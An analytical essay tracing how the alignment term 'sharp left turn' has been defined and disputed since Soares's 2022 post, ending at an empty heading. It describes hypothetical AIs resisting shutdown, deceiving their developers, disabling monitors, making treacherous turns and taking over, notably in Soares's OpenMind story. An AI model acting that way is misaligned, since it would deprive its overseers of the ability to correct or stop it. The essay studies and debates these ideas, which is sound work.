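Soares introduced the sharp left turn in a June 2022 post as a danger that could arrive without recursive self-improvement. The post's main claim is that an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment. Soares expected some team to eventually build an AI that worked well enough outside its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and he thought such an AI could threaten the whole world more or less on its own. He had cut the post from a longer draft with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger, and wrote that he was not "terribly happy" with it.

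### Why capabilities would spread and alignment would not

Soares's argument starts with the skills that different tasks share. An AI that trains on chess, logistics and chemistry has to plan ahead and keep its beliefs accurate in all three. Soares compares this to arithmetic, which follows the same rules whether people are pooling and dividing apples, coins or bricks. Many kinds of training should therefore push an AI towards the same general ways of thinking. He calls this an "attractor well", because a ball will roll to the bottom of a valley from many starting points.

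These ways of thinking work for almost any goal. A navigation program with a better map and a faster search will find a quicker route to any address, but neither improvement determines where the driver wants to go. Soares calls the AI's goal a "free parameter", and he sees no comparably strong force pulling it towards the goal its developers prefer.

Yudkowsky had explained this difference earlier that month in his essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. When an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. But training can't correct a goal that produces the right behaviour in every training case and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a delivery robot trains in a town where every customer has a green door. If it misjudged where the doors were, its score would fall. But it would get a perfect score whether it had learned to deliver to customers or to green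 doors.

The last step of the argument concerns the restraints that developers add. An AI can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running. Suppose its developers have trained it to accept being shut down, and it also wants to prove theorems. These aims never conflict while it can plan only a few minutes ahead. Once it can plan years ahead, it can work out that being shut down would mean proving fewer theorems, and perhaps how to prevent a shutdown. Soares expects this incentive to override the trained habit, much as learning arithmetic overrides a child's earlier mistakes. In his list, Yudkowsky compares such a restraint to teaching a system that understands arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give that answer in training, but the exception will probably break down on new problems.

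Soares describes two kinds of failure. The AI's goal may never have been what its developers thought, so that its good behaviour was "shallow" all along, or a restraint that once worked may stop working as the AI becomes more capable. To prevent the first, developers would need a way to find out what the AI is aiming at, and to prevent the second, they would need restraints that a much more intelligent system has no reason to remove.

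One commenter under Soares's post asked why an AI should learn to pursue goals coherently before it becomes superhuman at science, or at about the same time. The two abilities might not arrive together even if they have the same underlying structure. Matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level, but the industrial revolution did not let anyone make large amounts of matter out of energy. All the electricity the world generates in a year, converted with perfect efficiency, would make little more than a tonne. This is a strong objection, because the comparison with arithmetic supports only the claim that an AI will become good at solving problems, while the last step of the argument also requires it to pursue its own goal persistently enough to resist being shut down.

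Other commenters questioned whether alignment lacks a well. One compared capabilities to the Grand Canyon and human values to a teacup. Something that lands partway down either will roll to the bottom, but the canyon is much easier to hit. On this view, developers could succeed if they aimed precisely enough, although the commenter also expected gains in capability to destroy any human values the AI already had. Another commenter thought the pull towards certain ways of weighing values against one another might be even stronger than the pull towards capability. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also sets out a case that alignment generalizes further than capabilities.

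### Natural selection and contraception

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that lead to more copies of themselves, including copies in an animal's relatives. Biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness, and Soares treats it as the one goal that evolution trained our ancestors for. An ape eats because it is hungry and has sex because it feels good. It can't work out that eating will help it pass on its genes, but in its usual surroundings both habits serve that goal well.

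Humans can work out that eating and sex help spread their genes, but this didn't become their reason for doing either, and they invented condoms. Their abilities, meanwhile, extended far beyond anything evolution had selected for. People reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. In a footnote, Soares adds that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate but don't want to rewire their brains to enjoy a good meal only as a means to reproduction.

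In a follow-up post in July 2022, Soares argued that evolution could not correct this because much of what modern humans can do is stored in culture and textbooks, which changed far faster than genes. He expected an AI to make many of its gains in a similar way, outside gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its errors. This was his answer to the hope that every training step would make an AI slightly more capable and slightly better aligned. If the AI learns most of what makes it dangerous by thinking and reading, those steps may come too rarely to keep its goals aligned.

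Some readers didn't accept that humans are an example of failed alignment. One called it a "super bizarre argument", since humans are among the most successful species ever by any measure of genetic fitness, and many nobles deliberately planned to extend their bloodlines. This is a fair point about results so far, but Soares's claim is about motives, and most people don't choose how many children to have by calculating the spread of their genes. The example leaves open how much harm follows when motives and results diverge, because for humans they have diverged only a little.

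Another reader objected that evolution never tried to produce creatures that cared about genetic fitness, so its failure is weak evidence about how developers will do when they try to align an AI. A defender of the post replied that evolution never tried to produce nuclear physicists or chess players either, and humans became both. The reply shows that general intelligence brings abilities nobody selected for, but not how well developers could do if they looked for bad goals and trained against them. Soares accepted that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection had. Human evolution, his example, is also the only case of its kind. In the discussion of *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope denies that what caused the change in humans will also act on AI.

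### OpenMind before and after the turn

Soares also tells a story about a fictional AI team called OpenMind. The team trains its systems in many video games and simulations and finds that they readily pursue an objective described in English. It trains them to let characters designated as operators remove them from a game. It also teaches them to have little impact on their surroundings by stopping them from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. It asks them moral questions, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, and they learn to answer these as well as they answer any others. The team concludes that "this alignment thing sure was easy".

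Then one system takes the sharp left turn, and some of its training survives. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and it still avoids that mistake. But its training to accept shutdown fails, and it begins to want to avoid shutdown and to deceive the team when that is useful. The team had used similar methods for both lessons, but the first survives because accurate beliefs help with any goal, while accepting shutdown gets in the way of most.

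Soares denied that OpenMind's tests should have reassured anyone. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but he saw no reason to think that a much more intelligent chimpanzee would be more willing than a much more intelligent squirrel to give up its hunger for the sake of genetic fitness. He expected AI systems to keep improving on alignment tests before the turn, and developers to feel safer than they should. Good results on moral questions are therefore compatible with his argument, and he had predicted them.

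### The claims inside the term

The original sharp left turn combines four claims.

| Component claim | Human evolution | The OpenMind story |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalize far | People build rockets without having evolved to do so | The system becomes skilled far outside its games and simulations |
| Alignment does not | People who understand genetic fitness still use contraception | The system stops accepting shutdown |
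| The same transition produces both | General intelligence made rockets and contraception possible | Both changes follow from one turn |
| The result is powerful enough to threaten the world | Humans dominate other species | Soares doesn't say what the system does next |

Someone can accept the first two claims without the third. For example, an AI might become good at every science and remain obedient for years, until a careless update changes its goals. This would be dangerous, but the AI's general ability would not have caused the failure, and a more careful company could avoid it. They can also accept the first three claims without the fourth. An AI that outgrows its training and its restraints might still be one of a hundred equally capable systems, most of which people control.

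The fourth claim has the least support in the post. Soares considers the objection that a larger organization, such as a government, would already have a slightly weaker AI that could stop any one system from taking control of the future. This resembles Christiano's argument that someone will build a slightly worse AI first. Soares answers that the arrival of humans abruptly changed what animals could do. For example, he notes that with machines we fly faster and higher than any bird and carry far more. He lists several replies he has heard, including that culture gave humans their advantage and that nothing in our existing culture could beat us in the same way. He then says he won't argue the point further.

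A commenter noticed a gap in this answer. It took a large population of humans working together to outcompete all the other animals. The comparison with evolution suggests that many AIs together could overtake humanity, but it gives little reason to expect one AI to do it alone. Soares would need a separate argument for that, such as the ones Yudkowsky gave in 2008 for a local takeoff.

### What the post excludes

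In his fourth footnote, Soares uses the example of humans to argue that recursive self-improvement is only one route to a sharp left turn. Humans don't understand or control their own minds well enough to improve them recursively, but they easily outstrip every other animal. A company could therefore train a larger model by ordinary methods and see it take a sharp left turn even if the model never changed its own code.

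One commenter thought the human example was less clear than this. Humanity as a whole arguably did foom, though no individual can. Language let many people work on one problem, and writing gave them an external memory. Both helped support a larger population, which produced more inventions. An AI that improved in this way would be recursively self-improving only in the broadest sense, since humans did it without redesigning their brains.

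The argument would hold even if human values were simple to describe. In the July post, Soares considered an AI whose only task is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal is simple to state because diamond is carbon atoms in a particular lattice, but he thought nobody knew how to make an AI keep pursuing it after the turn. Developers could train the AI to make diamond-like things in many settings, and it might still do something else afterward, as humans did when they invented birth control.

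Soares was pessimistic about alignment because almost nobody was working on its central difficulty, not because he thought it was hopeless. He thought the problem resembled other scientific problems that people had solved, and he said that one of his least favourite misconceptions was that he considered it extraordinarily difficult. In July, he counted about three lines of MIRI-supported research that attacked part of the central difficulty, and at least nine approaches that either assumed it away or tried to get around it. He warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. His forecast was "death by problem not assailed". Someone could therefore expect a sharp left turn and still be quite hopeful if they thought many researchers would take up the problem in time.

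### Does "sharp" mean sudden?

Soares's wording gives readers reason to connect the sharp left turn with a sudden jump. He writes in the first post that the AI's alignment fails "in the same stroke that its capabilities leap forward", and that its capabilities then "quickly improve". In the July follow-up, systems that take the turn "rapidly" become capable in new fields, and misalignments that an AI had not noticed in itself are "suddenly" relevant. A commenter defending the first post explained that Soares was using natural selection to argue against the idea that AI progress will be continuous.

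However, most of the steps in Soares's argument don't mention time. An AI could take ten years to slide into the attractor well, and its goals could still fail to follow. The metaphor also allows for a slow change, since a car can make a sharp turn at low speed. Yudkowsky treats speed and generalization separately in his list, which MIRI published. In item 15, he writes that "fast capability gains seem likely" and may break many safeguards at once. In items 21 and 22, he argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. A reader could reject item 15 and accept the other two, but the single phrase "sharp left turn" makes the two ideas harder to separate.

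The human example doesn't show how fast the change would be. In Yudkowsky's account, modern humans rose over 50,000 years, farming began about 40,000 years in, and contraception and most other technology came in a short burst after that. The burst was very fast compared with natural selection, which needs many generations to change a species, but thousands of years would be enough time for people to notice a problem and respond. An AI's gains could likewise outpace its training and still leave its developers months or years to act, or they could leave no time at all.

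The speed of the turn matters because it affects whether anyone could repair the damage. One commenter under Soares's post argued that if capabilities grew gradually, developers could keep adding training data and correct each failure as it appeared. The commenter admitted that this would stop working once people could no longer judge the AI's output. It would also fail if the AI hid its goals. Another commenter pointed out that some plans depend on using an AI that is slightly smarter than humans but not yet dangerous, and that a sudden turn would leave almost no time to use one. A slow turn would be less dangerous than a fast one, but it would still be a sharp left turn by the four claims in the table.

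### Can anyone test it?

Soares anticipated the objection that he would keep believing in the turn whatever happened. He replied that he was naming in advance some results that should not count against his view, such as a language model learning to answer moral questions. He also admitted that, inconveniently, if he was right, people who were sceptical in 2022 would probably remain so until it was too late. In July, he repeated that he did not expect much more advance evidence than people already had.

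Part of this answer is sound. Evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under that theory. Suppose someone gives the sharp left turn a 50 per cent chance and thinks an AI would pass a moral test 90 per cent of the time if a turn were coming, and always if it were not. One pass should lower their estimate only to about 47 per cent, but ten independent passes would lower it to about 26 per cent, so weak evidence can add up. Soares could reasonably say, though, that the tests aren't independent, since they all examine systems that haven't yet taken the turn. If an AI is equally likely to pass whether or not a turn is coming, then passes shouldn't change the estimate, however many there are.

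Soares listed three things that could change his mind about the sharp left turn. One was a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his model. Another was an AI that passed certain capability thresholds without taking the turn, though he said only that he would "hopefully" recognize those thresholds when he saw them. The last was a full superintelligence that had not taken the turn, though he agreed that this evidence would come too late to be useful.

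These conditions show that the claim could be false, but they are hard to test, because the first would take a major scientific advance and the second has no stated threshold. The separate claims are easier to test than the whole. Researchers could train an AI on some skills and some restraints, then measure how well each survives as its tasks become less like its training. If restraints regularly lasted longer than skills, that would be evidence against the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. One commenter suggested looking at grokking and similar jumps in today's networks, but asked whether Soares expected the jump behind a sharp left turn to be of a larger kind. If he did, he could dismiss all such results as coming from systems that weren't yet general enough. To rule that out, he would have to say how general an AI would need to become without a sharp left turn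 for him to give up the theory.

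## Later meanings of "sharp left turn"

The passage in which Soares introduced the term is ambiguous. The failure of alignment could be part of the turn, or a consequence he expected once an AI's capabilities generalized. Later writers adopted both readings, and many also described the turn as sudden, though most of his argument did not require it to be.

### From alignment to alignment techniques

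On 12 August 2022, two months after Soares's post, Victoria Krakovna and other members of DeepMind's alignment team broke the term down into three main claims: capabilities will generalize to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work will fail during this transition, and humans won't be able to intervene. They marked as optional the claims that capabilities in different domains will all generalize at the same time and that they will do so in a single jump.

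The version of *Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model* on Krakovna's own blog combines the August post with a second part from November. It opens with a shorter definition, describing the turn as "a possible rapid increase in AI system capabilities" that could stop alignment methods from working. Taken literally, "rapid" excludes a slow turn, which the August breakdown allows because people might notice what was happening and still fail to solve the problem in time.

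Both versions also shift the term's focus from the AI's alignment to the techniques developers use to align it. Suppose a company monitors its AI by reading its written reasoning, and a new version reasons without writing anything. The technique has failed, but the AI's goals may be as good as before. In Soares's story about OpenMind, by contrast, the AI itself stops accepting shutdown.

His claim that the AI could threaten the world almost by itself becomes the weaker claim that humans can't intervene. The team still had that threat in mind, since it thought generalization mattered precisely because nobody will train an AI to disempower humanity.

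The breakdown still covers possible causes of the turn, as Soares did. For example, an AI might write notes to itself and learn from them faster than training changes it, which could produce a gradual turn. Or its skills in many fields might all depend on one missing ability, such as understanding its own situation, and become much more useful once it has that ability, which would probably produce a sudden turn.

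### Jumps on a test

Three weeks later, a LessWrong post titled "We may be able to see sharp left turns coming" treated the sharp left turn as the most notable example of abrupt generalization. Its main evidence came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. On seven tasks, accuracy stayed low until the models reached a certain size and then rose sharply, but the probability the models gave the correct answer had been rising smoothly all along.

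*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) explains that some measures of success make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the symbols are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one symbol right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance that one symbol is right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
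|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on each symbol rises from 50 to 70 per cent still seems useless, but at 90 per cent it gets the whole answer right about a third of the time. The paper also reports that changing the measure alone produced apparent jumps in vision systems.

The September post suggested tracking deception and power-seeking in the same way, so that researchers could see them becoming more likely before any model acted on them. This keeps a connection with alignment, but one commenter reasonably doubted that the post was about the same concept as Soares's. A jump in accuracy on one test doesn't show that an AI can now work in new domains. Even if it could, the smooth curve beneath the jump wouldn't show that its goals would survive the change.

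Another commenter defined the sharp left turn simply as "a sudden change in capabilities" and asked how a trend in misalignment could reveal one in advance. According to a clarification in the post, the method might show whether a turn towards misalignment was coming, but not when. Even that may be optimistic, because in one published example the probabilities that models gave to right and wrong answers both rose slowly with model size up to a certain point. A rising curve alone therefore doesn't show which behaviour will become dominant.

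By the end of September the term was also being used in the plural. In a post titled "It matters when the first sharp left turn happens", Adam Jermyn worried about turns near human-level ability, because researchers would have had no chance to study deceptive systems beforehand. He suggested putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment failures, to study "left turns" in practice. Soares had used the term for the change that makes an AI dangerous to the whole world. Jermyn's use still involved a failure of alignment, but it could happen in an AI too weak to threaten anyone.

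### Leong's question and a bend in a curve

On 9 December 2022, Chris Leong asked on LessWrong how people defined the term, which seemed to have entered wide use without a crisp definition. He thought that Soares's post defined it as capabilities generalizing further than values. But the term also seemed to suggest four other things:

- the change happens, or starts to matter, when the AI reaches a certain level of power
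- the AI's capabilities increase very fast
- the AI then makes a treacherous turn
- the AI switches very fast from seeming aligned to acting treacherously.

In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against its developers once it is strong enough to succeed. It may have had the same bad goal all along, so neither its goals nor its abilities need to change at that moment.

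Leong's list separates how fast an AI's capabilities grow from how fast it stops obeying people. An AI might spend ten years getting better at every science and then disable its monitors in one morning. Another might become superhuman in a week and grow less obedient over several years. If a writer calls both cases sharp left turns because something in each happens fast, readers can't tell which change people would have time to react to.

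One reply pointed Leong to the machine-learning researcher Ethan Caballero, who took "sharp left turn" to mean a transition from slower to faster improvement on a scaling curve. This curve shows how AI performance changes as developers increase a quantity, x, such as computing power, training data or model size. If the error follows a power law, b × x^(−c), the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If c is 0.1, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 21 per cent.

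Caballero's *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* proposes a formula for curves that bend. With one bend, and leaving out any error that remains at unlimited scale, it is

error = b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The bend lies at x = d. Far below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the line has a slope of −c₀. Far above d, that factor is close to (x/d)^(−c₁), so the slope becomes −(c₀ + c₁). If c₀ is 0.1 and c₁ is 0.4, ten times the computing power cuts the error by 21 per cent well before the bend and by 68 per cent well after it. A small f makes the bend sharp. Caballero thought a gradual bend might be predictable from smaller systems, but predicting what follows a sharp one would take very many training runs near the bend.

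This formula does not require alignment to change. Caballero reported dramatic bends for networks trained only to add four-digit numbers, which have no shutdown switch to resist and no plans. A general AI's test errors could also start falling faster while it accepted shutdown as reliably as before. Both cases would be sharp left turns by Caballero's definition. The definition would exclude an AI that learned to plan years ahead and stopped accepting shutdown while its errors kept following a straight line.

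According to the paper, the same formula can describe measures of alignment. A researcher could plot two curves for the same series of AI systems, one for their skill in unfamiliar domains and one for their obedience there. In a turn in Soares's sense, skill would rise while obedience fell. Caballero also expected that control over AI might improve until systems surpassed human comprehension and then get worse. That prediction is much closer to Soares's than a change in the slope of capabilities is.

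### Pope's objection to evolution

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 2023), Pope accepted that humans had taken a sharp left turn but argued that the causes were specific to evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of that learning is lost when they die, and only slow genetic change carries over. Humans found a way to pass on some of what they learn through culture.

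Pope estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that natural selection makes one. Even if people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would then accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Human progress could therefore accelerate enormously even though individual brains had improved only gradually.

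Unlike evolution, AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning inside each step of training and then delete the results. They do train each new model from scratch, which loses what earlier models learned, but each model uses much more computing power than the one before. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, recovering the computing power used on all earlier models would add only about 11 per cent to the newest model's total. Pope compares evolution to a company whose cars explode because the insane clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps, and other carmakers can learn almost nothing from its accidents.

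He also objects to using contraception as evidence of failed alignment. Modern people learned what to want in the modern world, rather than growing up in the Stone Age and bringing their habits with them. In machine-learning terms, ancient and modern humans come from two different training runs, so the difference in their behaviour doesn't show how one trained system will behave in a new setting.

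Pope and Soares disagree directly about capabilities. Pope thinks human abilities became so broad because people kept improving and extending their "training data", partly through science. He sees no reason to expect an AI to suddenly become more general unless its training data also expands. Soares expects skills shared across tasks, such as planning, to make an AI capable far beyond its training data.

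On alignment, they mostly discuss different things. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and doesn't expect any of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the techniques. One of the techniques is training a model on people's judgments of its answers. If this works for one design, Pope expects that ordinary engineering can make it work for the next. He is less confident about methods that depend on a model's internal structure.

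Pope's evidence concerns whether developers can align the next model in the same way as the last. It bears directly on the account by Krakovna's team, in which alignment techniques fail. Soares, however, was asking whether one AI's goals will survive its own growth in ability. Even if Pope is right about all eighty-eight pairs, an AI might still resist shutdown once it can plan years ahead. One reader accepted that the advances on Pope's list looked harmless but thought only larger ones would be a real test.

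Pope's essay also does not rule out a fast takeoff. He thought one could happen if AIs contributed to AI research or sought out their own new training data. The second possibility worried him more because the resulting feedback loop could move an AI away from human values, though he considered the risk manageable.

### What the annual review tried to restore

Around the end of 2023, the LessWrong reviewer who complained that people in the field had missed the mechanism in Soares's post also tried to describe that mechanism. Early in training, a neural network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goals. Training strengthens the parts that are best at achieving goals, until a more coherent planner dominates the network. The change might be abrupt, as in grokking.

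Planners with different goals can score equally well, so the new planner may not share the goals that the old collection pursued. Similarly, a company might replace a team of clerks with one brilliant manager because doing so raises profits, without checking whether the manager cares about what the clerks cared about. On this account, the goals could change even if the network's early goals were exactly what the developers wanted.

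The reviewer's complaint seems justified for uses like Caballero's, which contain no such process. But the reviewer's mechanism also differs somewhat from the one in Soares's follow-up of July 2022. The reviewer describes a change that training makes to the network, while Soares expected an AI to make many of its gains outside training, by thinking and reading. Researchers could check the reviewer's version by comparing a network's goals at different stages of training. Checking Soares's would also require watching what a system does as it learns after training has stopped.

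### What "alignment generalizes further" means

Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities, which seems to contradict Soares's claim. Byrnes summarizes the argument in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and attributes it to both Millidge and Pope. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, Byrnes knows he is against making a super-plague, even though he doesn't know how to make one. So if an AI can learn human preferences at all, it can learn preferences about things that neither it nor anyone else can yet do, and it can ask when it is unsure.

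Millidge makes a good argument that an AI's knowledge of what humans want can be more advanced than its other abilities. A critic replied that nobody on the other side had denied this. The critic expected a superintelligence to understand perfectly well what humans want but not to care. Soares's post supports this reply, since the OpenMind system in it also learns to answer moral questions well.

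The slogan that capabilities generalize further than alignment has caused similar confusion. One reader first took it to mean that an AI's skills will work in a wider range of situations than its honesty or kindness will. The reader later decided that the person using it meant that training on human feedback will by default produce general skills but not robust good motives, so the AI would have no robust honesty to generalize in the first place.

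| What "alignment generalizes" could mean | Who mainly discusses it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI knows what people would want in a new situation | Millidge | Ask it to predict people's judgments of unfamiliar plans |
| The AI still acts on what people want as it becomes more capable | Soares | See whether it obeys when obedience costs it something it seeks |
| The same alignment techniques work on new AI designs | Pope | Apply an old technique to a new design |

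An AI could pass the test in the top row and fail the one below it. At least one reader recommended studying both sides for this reason, thinking that each might be valid. But Millidge's argument still matters for alignment, because an AI that wanted to do what people wish would need to know what that is.

### Byrnes and learning without a teacher

In January 2025, Byrnes used "sharp left turn" to mean the start of open-ended autonomous learning. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new data. They generate ideas, reject the inconsistent ones, and build on the rest.

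AlphaZero, a game-playing program, can improve at chess in much the same way because the rules always determine who has won. Proof-checking software can play the same role in mathematics. Philosophy, military strategy and running a business have no equivalent check, so an AI would need something like the human sense of whether an idea is plausible. Byrnes thought that no publicly available AI in early 2025 combined all three steps to any significant degree. A model might detect a mistake during a conversation, but it couldn't permanently remove the belief that caused it. He warned that this assessment could soon be out of date.

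Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. He replaces it with a story about Ev, a minor goddess who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev gives them a taste for sugar so they will eat ripe fruit, and a liking for novelty so they will explore. She tests them in Africa, where everything works, and then leaves. When she returns, they have ice cream, video games and birth control.

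Ev's choice was reasonable for the world she knew, but humans then created a different one. Byrnes expects that an AI that learns on its own will likewise change its situation by inventing new technologies and ideas. As in Yudkowsky's argument, experience would keep correcting the AI's beliefs but not its goals.

Byrnes does disagree with Pope about data. Pope expects an AI to struggle to master a new field without gathering data from it. Byrnes thinks good theorists can extract far more from existing data than others do, and he says he often finds useful results in poorly analysed neuroscience papers. Researchers could test this by giving an AI a fixed library of biology papers and measuring how long it keeps making discoveries without new experiments.

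Byrnes and Millidge disagree less than their slogans suggest. Millidge's argument works well if people approve every step, because the AI can ask them about each new option. Byrnes worries about an AI that keeps learning and acting with little supervision, which he thinks people will eventually build. He considers several ways such an AI might stay obedient and is mostly pessimistic, but he says one of the crucial steps is neither fine by default nor doomed.

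Byrnes therefore treats the failure of alignment as a likely consequence of the turn, not as part of its definition. This fits one reading of Soares's original passage. But an AI that began to learn on its own and remained perfectly obedient would have taken a sharp left turn in Byrnes's sense, and would have shown that Soares's main claim was false.

Byrnes doesn't require the turn to be sudden either. It could happen in a single training run with a better learning method, but he thinks a more gradual turn is more likely, perhaps over a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time.

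### Smooth progress as grounds for optimism

People misunderstood each other in a discussion under Byrnes's review, even though one of them had just explained the term at length. A commenter was optimistic because developers give language models a much more detailed picture of human wishes than Ev gave to humans, and because AI progress should be fairly gradual. The commenter cited Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for training rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. By that estimate, a 10 per cent improvement in accuracy takes nearly seven times as much computing power, and doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much. With gradual progress, developers could correct each generation of models before building the next.

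Byrnes replied that the commenter's point about gradual progress amounted to saying that no sharp left turn had happened yet and so none ever would, though he admitted he was being uncharitable. The commenter had meant only to address how fast a turn would happen, because "sharp left turn" made them picture "something getting out of control overnight".

Smooth progress is some evidence against an overnight disaster, but much weaker evidence about the turn Byrnes described. He pointed out that humans have basically the same brains as 100,000 years ago, yet went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without any outsider giving them bigger brains or new training. Language models had improved because people kept giving them more layers, more data and better training. A smooth record of such improvements doesn't show what will happen when a model can improve without people making these changes.

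Byrnes also guessed that the commenter would take this to mean recursive self-improvement, which the commenter had already named as something that could undermine the argument. He ruled that out too, since humans got from stone tools to nuclear weapons by learning more with the brains they had, not by breeding more intelligent descendants.

The commenter then said they had understood the review all along, found autonomous learning frightening too, and had been answering arguments about scaling they had seen elsewhere. They didn't think they disagreed much with Byrnes. The commenter would be surprised by a turn that came without any warning if progress were continuous, which is compatible with Byrnes's forecast of a transition lasting perhaps a couple of years.

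They may still have disagreed, without saying so, about whether models become more capable mainly when developers release new ones. The commenter assumed that they do when reasoning that if each model is only 10 per cent more capable than the last, alignment techniques that work on one should work on the next. An AI that learned on its own might be only slightly better than its predecessor at release and far better a year later. Small steps between models would then be less reassuring, and developers would need to know how much an AI can learn between safety checks.

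### Uses in 2025 and 2026

LessWrong's page for the term, last edited in December 2024, defines it roughly as Soares did. In that definition, an AI's capabilities generalize across many domains as it trains, but the alignment properties that held earlier do not. The definition doesn't mention speed or a threat to the world. People still add posts to the page, including one from March 2026, but a post's presence there doesn't show what its author means by the term.

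A September 2025 post on "optimization slack" also keeps the failure of alignment as part of the term's meaning, but its explanation doesn't require a sudden jump. It compares learning methods that correct a system after every step with methods that wait until the end of an episode. The system can drift further from its original goal when corrections are less frequent, especially if it contains another learning process.

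Other people use the phrase for a jump in abilities alone. The undated *Timelines explanation post part 1 of ?* gives a small chance that a new algorithm would allow "a surprisingly discontinuous sharp left turn in abilities", and does not mention goals in that passage. The word "discontinuous" suggests that the writer did not think "sharp left turn" made the suddenness clear enough by itself.

| Use | Capabilities | Alignment | Speed |
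|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna's team, August 2022 | Generalize to many domains | Techniques fail | A jump is optional |
| Krakovna's blog | Increase | Methods may fail | Rapid |
| Caballero's view, December 2022 | Improve faster with scale | Not mentioned | A bend, sharp or gradual |
| LessWrong's page, December 2024 | Generalize to many domains | Does not generalize | Not mentioned |
| Byrnes, January 2025 | Grow through autonomous learning | May fail as a result | Need not be overnight |
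| Commenter under Byrnes's review, 2025 | Not mentioned | AI gets out of control | Overnight |

An early 2026 exchange on LessWrong comes closest to using the term just for an AI that starts behaving badly. It took place under a post about warning shots, which are public displays of misalignment that fall short of catastrophe. The post described an older view in which AI would go quickly from seeming fine to defeating humanity, without any such warning. A commenter quoted the words "AKA a sharp left turn" and objected that this was a treacherous turn. The commenter called "sharp left turn" an awful name because "everyone confuses it with a treacherous turn", and explained that a sharp left turn happens during training and is a change in the AI's capabilities. This explanation separates the two terms again but leaves out that alignment fails to generalize.

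## The 2025 dispute over whether a book's argument needs foom

In September 2025, Clara Collier criticized a book on AI risk for relying on foom and barely defending it. She soon agreed that her wording had been too extreme, but kept a narrower version of the objection. A reply to her review preserves much of her original wording, so we can compare it with the revised text and see which disagreements disappeared along with the word "foom".

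The book was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any superintelligence people build with methods like today's will kill everyone. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In *More Was Possible* (2025), published in the magazine Asterisk, Collier also worries about superintelligent AI, but thinks different accounts of how AI might take over call for different policies. She thinks the chip proposal follows from a very specific set of beliefs, one being that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can counter.

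Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied the same month in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He objected mainly to Collier's claims that the book's case depends on an intelligence explosion and that gradual progress would give people more than one chance to align a superintelligence.

### What Collier changed

The table compares passages that Harms quoted with the current version of the review. He shortened some quotations, so small differences may be due to his edits.

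| Subject of the passage | First version, as Harms quotes it | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| What Yudkowsky and Soares fail to defend | "an intelligence explosion" | "fast takeoff" |
| Where that idea is a "key plank" | "the MIRI story" | "previous iterations of the MIRI story" |
| How much depends on it | "load-bearing for everything that follows" | Without "some radical discontinuity", certain doom is very hard to believe |
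| What present AIs are unlike | "the thing on the other side of FOOM" | "the superintelligence we’ll have to deal with" |

In a comment under Harms's post, Collier said that some of her drafts had tried to distinguish between foom, intelligence explosions, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, but that she had then chosen "the most extreme formulation", which she now considered inaccurate. She still thought that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AGI is radically discontinuous with earlier systems.

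Collier's revision is incomplete. Near the start, she still describes foom much as Yudkowsky did in 2008, treats it as essential to the next step in MIRI's story, and writes that the story makes up roughly the first two thirds of the book. Someone reading the review today could easily think she still makes the claim she withdrew.

The review also seems to combine foom with the sharp left turn. Collier says Yudkowsky argued that an AI's values would suddenly change while it improved itself into a superintelligence, and she adds that Soares still believed this in 2022. She most likely means the sharp left turn, but Soares had written that it doesn't require self-improvement. Harms didn't recognize the argument as Yudkowsky's. He remembered Yudkowsky arguing that nobody knew how to write the right values into an AI by hand, or how to write a procedure that would find them.

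Collier defines her replacement term, "fast takeoff", as AI going "rapidly and sharply" from subhuman to superhuman on most or all intellectual tasks. The definition doesn't mention self-improvement or a single AI, but it still combines speed with a sudden jump, which are separate claims.

This makes Collier's exchange with Yudkowsky hard to interpret. She reports that he said, in response to the earlier version, that he doesn't believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees, because she finds his conclusions very hard to believe without a radical discontinuity. If Yudkowsky was talking about speed, they could both be right, since an argument might work at any speed and still need a discontinuity. Collier gives his response in only one sentence, so we can't tell whether he meant speed or discontinuity.

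### Five questions

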